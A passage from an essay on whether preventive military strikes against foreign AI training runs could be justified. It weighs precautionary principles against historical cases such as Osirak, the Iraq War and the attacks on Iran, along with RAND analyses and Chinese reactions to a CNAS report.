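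Neither repair helps the attacker much when the target has nuclear weapons. The missiles exist, their owners have plans for using them, and how a limited attack could become a general war is well understood. The case that a particular training run will end in extinction depends on more steps that nobody has observed. A knowledge condition strict enough to exclude the risk of war would almost certainly exclude the risk from the training run too. If both risks meet the condition, the rule about remedies excludes the strike and leaves inspections, sanctions and perhaps some forms of sabotage.

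In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows from John Rawls three conditions under which such caution makes sense: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes threats such as those of a mugger who claims to have magical powers.

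Maximin would favour a strike only if the strike ended the danger from AI for good. The worst outcome of striking would then be a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, while the worst outcome of allowing the run is that everyone dies. But a strike only delays development, so its worst realistic outcome is a nuclear war followed by another AI system killing the survivors, which is no better than the worst outcome of waiting. A verified halt by every country does better if inspections make a secret run unrealistic, because people then lose only the benefits of more advanced AI. Even this depends on Gardiner's second condition, and people who hope that AI will cure their diseases may care a great deal about those benefits.

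Gardiner's first condition also means that defenders of strikes cannot argue both from the worst case and from expected lives saved. They have reason to ignore probabilities and look only at the worst case if the estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to multiply by 8.2 billion lives, but then they cannot claim that a strike saves more lives in expectation than it takes.

The tie is easier to break when the target is an isolated country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. A strike there would still kill people, but it would not realistically start a war large enough to count as a catastrophe, so the precautionary principle would not forbid it if there were good evidence that the run was dangerous. Such a country would also be the least able to withstand sanctions, sabotage or the loss of its chip supply, so bombing it would rarely be necessary.

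## How precautionary reasons for force have been misused

A government can accept every limit on preventive force and still misjudge a danger, or exaggerate it because it wants a war for other reasons. Since 1945, presidents, generals and at least one philosopher have argued for attacking a country before it could build weapons of mass destruction. Their arguments are much like those people now make about AI, and the results are some of the best evidence of how such arguments work in practice.

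### Calls for war on the Soviet Union

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that once the Soviet Union had them too, a third world war would destroy civilisation. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States form a confederation to control all atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join. If Soviet leaders still refused after time to reflect, he thought that war would be justified and that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". In a 1948 letter he predicted that Soviet troops would overrun and ruin western Europe in such a war, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

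Russell hoped the threat would be enough. Ray Perkins, a philosopher who has defended him, stresses that Russell was mostly proposing a conditional threat, not an immediate attack. But Russell told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called.

Some American officials were blunter. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

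The people making these proposals knew very little about the Soviet programme. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one eight weeks after the estimate. American planners knew more about the harm a war would do. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people, and that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

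No attack took place, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war, but Russell's fear was not foolish. They came close to one in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the failure of nuclear deterrence in the long run as a statistical near-certainty. Russell was wrong, however, to believe that the world had to choose between an ultimatum now and annihilation later. He left out deterrence, arms control and luck, which together have so far prevented such a war for eight decades. Someone who says today that we must either bomb a data centre or die may be leaving out something similar, though a superintelligence might not give us that much time.

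### Israel's strike on Osirak

In 1981 Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a reactor France was building near Baghdad, to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. The inspections and the French technicians working at the site would have made it hard to divert much plutonium in secret, but Israeli leaders did not trust the inspectors to notice a diversion in time. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June.

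Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, but imposed no sanctions. Israel neither compensated Iraq nor let the inspectors in.

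For years, supporters of preventive strikes cited Osirak as proof that one quick raid can stop a nuclear programme. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to show that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. Iraqi scientists turned from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was slower and harder but easier to hide. A decade later they were close to being able to build a bomb, but Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

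The raid therefore destroyed a dangerous reactor but may have made Iraq more dangerous overall. Defenders can reply that Saddam would have wanted a bomb eventually and that losing the reactor forced him onto a harder route. We can't know what would have happened without the raid. McMahan, who saw a very strong case for it, was writing five years before Braut-Hegghammer's study appeared, so even a careful judge may have to assess a strike without knowing its most important effect. A government that bombed an AI company's inspected data centre might likewise learn years later that the attack had persuaded the other country's army to build a secret one.

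### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a briefing in November 2001 at which Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this way of thinking helped lead to the invasion of Iraq.

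Cheney's rule exaggerates the danger a hundredfold, although it sounds like an appeal to expected harm. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths, but a government that treats the attack as certain counts 100,000. The rule also can't guide the decision if the government applies it evenly, because an invasion has at least a 1 per cent chance of going disastrously wrong, and the government would have to treat that as certain too.

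The Bush administration feared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and might arm terrorists. American intelligence agencies told Congress much the same in October 2002, although State Department analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later.

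The governments' official legal case was that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and that this revived the Security Council's earlier permission to use force. The British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had advised that international law recognised no right to attack a threat that was not imminent. So although the governments argued for precaution in public, their legal case rested mainly on the ceasefire violations.

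In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of banned weapons. Violence had killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians by the end of 2011, according to the Iraq Body Count project. The group that became Islamic State grew out of the insurgency.

In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Jessica Stern, an expert on terrorism, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who studies risk, argue that the American security strategy behind the Iraq War applied the precautionary principle to terrorism. Under this 2002 strategy, the government would act before it had proof, and a suspected state had to show that it was harmless. The same administration had opposed this kind of reasoning in environmental policy, where it wanted firm evidence before paying to prevent a possible harm.

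Stern and Wiener criticise the government for examining the danger it wanted to remove while neglecting the dangers it would create, such as new recruits for terrorist groups and weapons passing into unknown hands. They do not object to precaution itself. The worry about weapons was realistic, since in October 2004 Iraq's interim government told the IAEA that about 340 tonnes of high explosive had disappeared from a site called Al Qaqaa, and blamed looting after the invasion. Stern and Wiener recommend that officials analyse the risks of a counterterrorism measure before adopting it, much as they already do for costly environmental rules, and that someone outside the agency proposing it check the analysis.

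Such a review would suit a proposed strike on a data centre, because the people most alarmed about AI are not usually those who know most about nuclear escalation. It would not work if the reviewers relied on the same intelligence as everyone else. In 2002, for example, many governments that opposed war with Iraq also believed that it had some banned weapons.

### The attacks on Iran

Iran is a harder case, because it really was enriching uranium far beyond what power stations need. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded President Trump of this in June, he said his intelligence chief was wrong.

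Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year or even a few months. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Israel told the Security Council it had acted against an existential and imminent threat, and the United States said it was defending Israel.

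Many international lawyers rejected these justifications. Marko Milanovic argued on the blog EJIL:Talk! that even lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence could not approve the Israeli attack, because there was no evidence that Iran had decided to use a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. Supporters of the attack replied that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least 2024, when they fired missiles at each other, so Israel did not need a new justification for using force. That argument would not justify bombing a data centre in peacetime.

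Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Trump again cited imminent threats and the need to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, added that Israel had been about to attack and that Iran would have responded by hitting American forces. Milanovic judged this war unlawful too. Iran retaliated against Israel and several Gulf states, including with the drone attacks on Amazon's data centres.

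On Rubio's reasoning, a country could create an imminent threat to itself by siding with an ally that was about to strike. The attacks of 2025 also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's uranium than before, so the decision in 2026 rested on poorer information. A first strike on an AI programme could have the same effect, because the owners would have a strong reason to hide their remaining chips.

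### What a handful of cases can show

We can't tell from four cases how often preventive force goes wrong. People remember Iraq because it went so badly, and other cases would make preventive force look better. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. Syria did not retaliate or, as far as anyone knows, rebuild it. Many historians think Britain and France should have used force against Germany when it remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936. Another case favours restraint: the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and China got the bomb but has never used it.

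All these cases also concern what a hostile government might do with a weapon, not whether well-meaning engineers might lose control of a machine. They are therefore better evidence about strikes to prevent domination by a rival than about strikes to prevent an accident.

The cases show some ways precautionary reasoning can fail. Governments relied on estimates that were badly wrong, some too high and others too low. They did not account for what the target would do next, and the public had little chance to check their claims before the fighting began. None of these problems is specific to nuclear weapons, and the secrecy of AI projects would probably make claims even harder for the public to check.

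Defenders of strikes reply that a reason for using force can be valid even if others have misused it. Germany faked a Polish attack on a German radio station in 1939 to justify its invasion, but Poland still had a right to defend itself. Likewise, a training run could be about to kill everyone even though the claims about Iraq were false.

This reply is correct about the argument, but defenders are also asking for permission to use force, and fallible governments would use that permission. Suppose that one large foreign training run in a hundred is dangerous, and that an intelligence agency recognises nine in ten dangerous runs but raises a false alarm over one in ten harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it will flag 9 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones, so a government that strikes at every alarm will make about twelve strikes for each dangerous run it hits. If each strike has the 3 per cent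 chance of starting a nuclear war assumed earlier, twelve strikes have about a 31 per cent chance of starting at least one.

These figures are also invented, and better intelligence would greatly improve the results. If the agency raised a false alarm over only one harmless run in a hundred, nearly half of the strikes would hit a dangerous run. But the agency in this example is honest, and a government that wanted a war anyway could lower its standards until it got an alarm. The treaty safeguards and outside reviews therefore matter more than the wording of the permission.

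### If every state may use the argument

The leading AI companies are American, though Americans who write about strikes usually imagine the target in China or North Korea. If expected catastrophe permits force and the same rule applies to every state, as Luban's test supposes, then China has at least as good a claim to use force as the United States does.

A Chinese official could make the case almost entirely from American statements. Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's warning came from inside Anthropic. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and observe that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. The official could cite these statements as evidence of recklessness and hostile ambition.

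Chinese analysts may not believe American companies that say they are private businesses and not an arm of the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a British company owned by Google, and those writers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Since then, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have each won Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

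The evidence against China is weaker in one respect, because Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who says that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story about such a race. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from competitive policies. Groups with such interests have exaggerated foreign threats before.

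The United States would struggle to show that force against China was necessary while its own companies were training more powerful models. The American government could lower the risk by stopping dangerous training at home, which would kill nobody and could not start a war. Until it has done that, it can hardly claim that only missiles would help. This objection is stronger than hypocrisy, which would not settle the matter alone, since a careless smoker may still put out a neighbour's fire. The United States might reply that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, but China would give the same reason for not stopping first.

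Countries with no frontier AI projects are in a better position to complain. Brazil or Kenya bears the risk of extinction without sharing much of the profit or the prestige, and neither could be accused of bombing a competitor. But such countries mostly lack the means to strike a data centre in California or Inner Mongolia, so even if every state had the same permission to use force, the states creating most of the danger would be the main ones able to use it.

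### Chinese reactions to the CNAS report

Reactions in China to Stokes's report give some idea of how a precautionary argument sounds to its target. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, wrote in September 2026 that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wants it to retaliate first against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and also against targets in the United States. He suggests fitting an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, at a cost of a few hundred million yuan, and urges China to build its arsenal to more than 1,000 nuclear warheads as fast as it can.

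Hu was speaking as a retired journalist, and he says officials on neither side discuss such a showdown in public. He also insists that he does not want a war and that firm threats will prevent one. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction reason in much the same way. But firing the intercontinental missile he describes could go wrong, because American officers who saw it coming could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear and would have less than an hour to decide what to do.

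Guancha, a nationalist news site, complained that CNAS had used a technology that does not exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It said that technological competition does not justify war, though it acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy. It also noted Stokes's admission that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technical secrets. This is relevant to whether the United States could know enough about a Chinese project to justify attacking it. Kankan News reported that Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety.

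Hu and Guancha both read the proposal as a plan to preserve American supremacy, which is reasonable given what CNAS was writing about. The proposal therefore did nothing to persuade them that superintelligence might endanger China as well, and Hu responded by asking for more nuclear weapons. Stokes had hoped that some forms of interference would be safer, and Wilkins quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Hu's threats are about military strikes, so they do not show that Stokes was wrong about cyberattacks.

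According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese article that cites Reuters, the US and Chinese governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for the middle of that month, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Public plans for bombing make such talks more urgent, but they also give each side a reason to hide its data centres from the other, which would make them impossible to inspect.

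### What makes a preventive attack likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when fear of AGI might lead to an attack. They consider four variables: the shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. They analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

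They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits badly with the moral case for strikes, because a state that already has AGI has accepted the risk of building it and would be attacking to stop others from getting it. Its leaders might still say they are preventing a catastrophe, since that sounds better than protecting a lead.

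*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, argues that the odds of an attack depend most on leaders' beliefs. The odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country to build AGI will stay ahead. If AGI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks harder by spreading AI work over many protected data centres. Like Mazarr's similar advice, this would also make a dangerous system harder to shut down.

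Karl Mueller, also of RAND, draws a related distinction in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. An AI race can cause a war only if leaders acquire a motive to attack and also decide that attacking is a good idea despite the risks. Their beliefs about the technology affect both more than the technology itself does. Mueller adds that China may not want to stop American progress. It might prefer to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case spying would serve it better than sabotage.

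In the same collection, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a nuclear power's weapons at once, without ever having rehearsed under real conditions. The defender could make this harder by using decoys and moving its launchers at random. If Fearon is right, a rival's AGI is much less of a threat to a nuclear state's survival than Hendrycks and Khoja believe. But Mueller's point still applies, because a government could go to war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that was never possible.

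Rendall and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion than Burdette and Demelash. They see three risks in a race to superintelligence: a rival may win, the competition may start a war, or humans may lose control of the AI. They see reasons to doubt that the competition would start a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again, especially if it became clear that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China could already fight over it.

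### Whether warnings about AI make war more likely

If an attack depends so heavily on what leaders believe, people who warn them about superintelligence may be making war more likely. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that most people would think it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed, but that the RAND study gives some reason to hesitate about informing them. Rendall and colleagues write that complacency about superintelligence may lower the risk of preventive war, but that it also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control.

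Different warnings about superintelligence give leaders different reasons to act. If a president hears that the first country to build it will rule the world, he has a reason to race and a reason to attack anyone who is winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about any belief that AGI brings a decisive advantage. If he hears instead that superintelligence will probably kill whoever builds it, winning loses its appeal. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding shared existential risks can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

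But a president who believes the warning about loss of control and has stopped his own country's projects may become more willing to attack a country that carries on. He may also believe that superintelligence is deadly in Chinese hands but manageable in American ones, which gives him both reasons to fight. Much of the public argument encourages this combination, because people who want to frighten politicians often mention Chinese dominance and human extinction in the same speech.

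Keeping quiet about the danger would probably not work. The companies announce their ambitions, researchers have resigned in public, and a government that first learned about the danger during a crisis would have less time to consider alternatives to force. It seems better to warn leaders early and specifically. Someone who fears loss of control should say that it threatens the builder too, that an American run can be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and that a strike may delay the danger by only a few years. Leaders who hear all of this have more reason to talk to the other side than leaders who hear only that the other side must not win.
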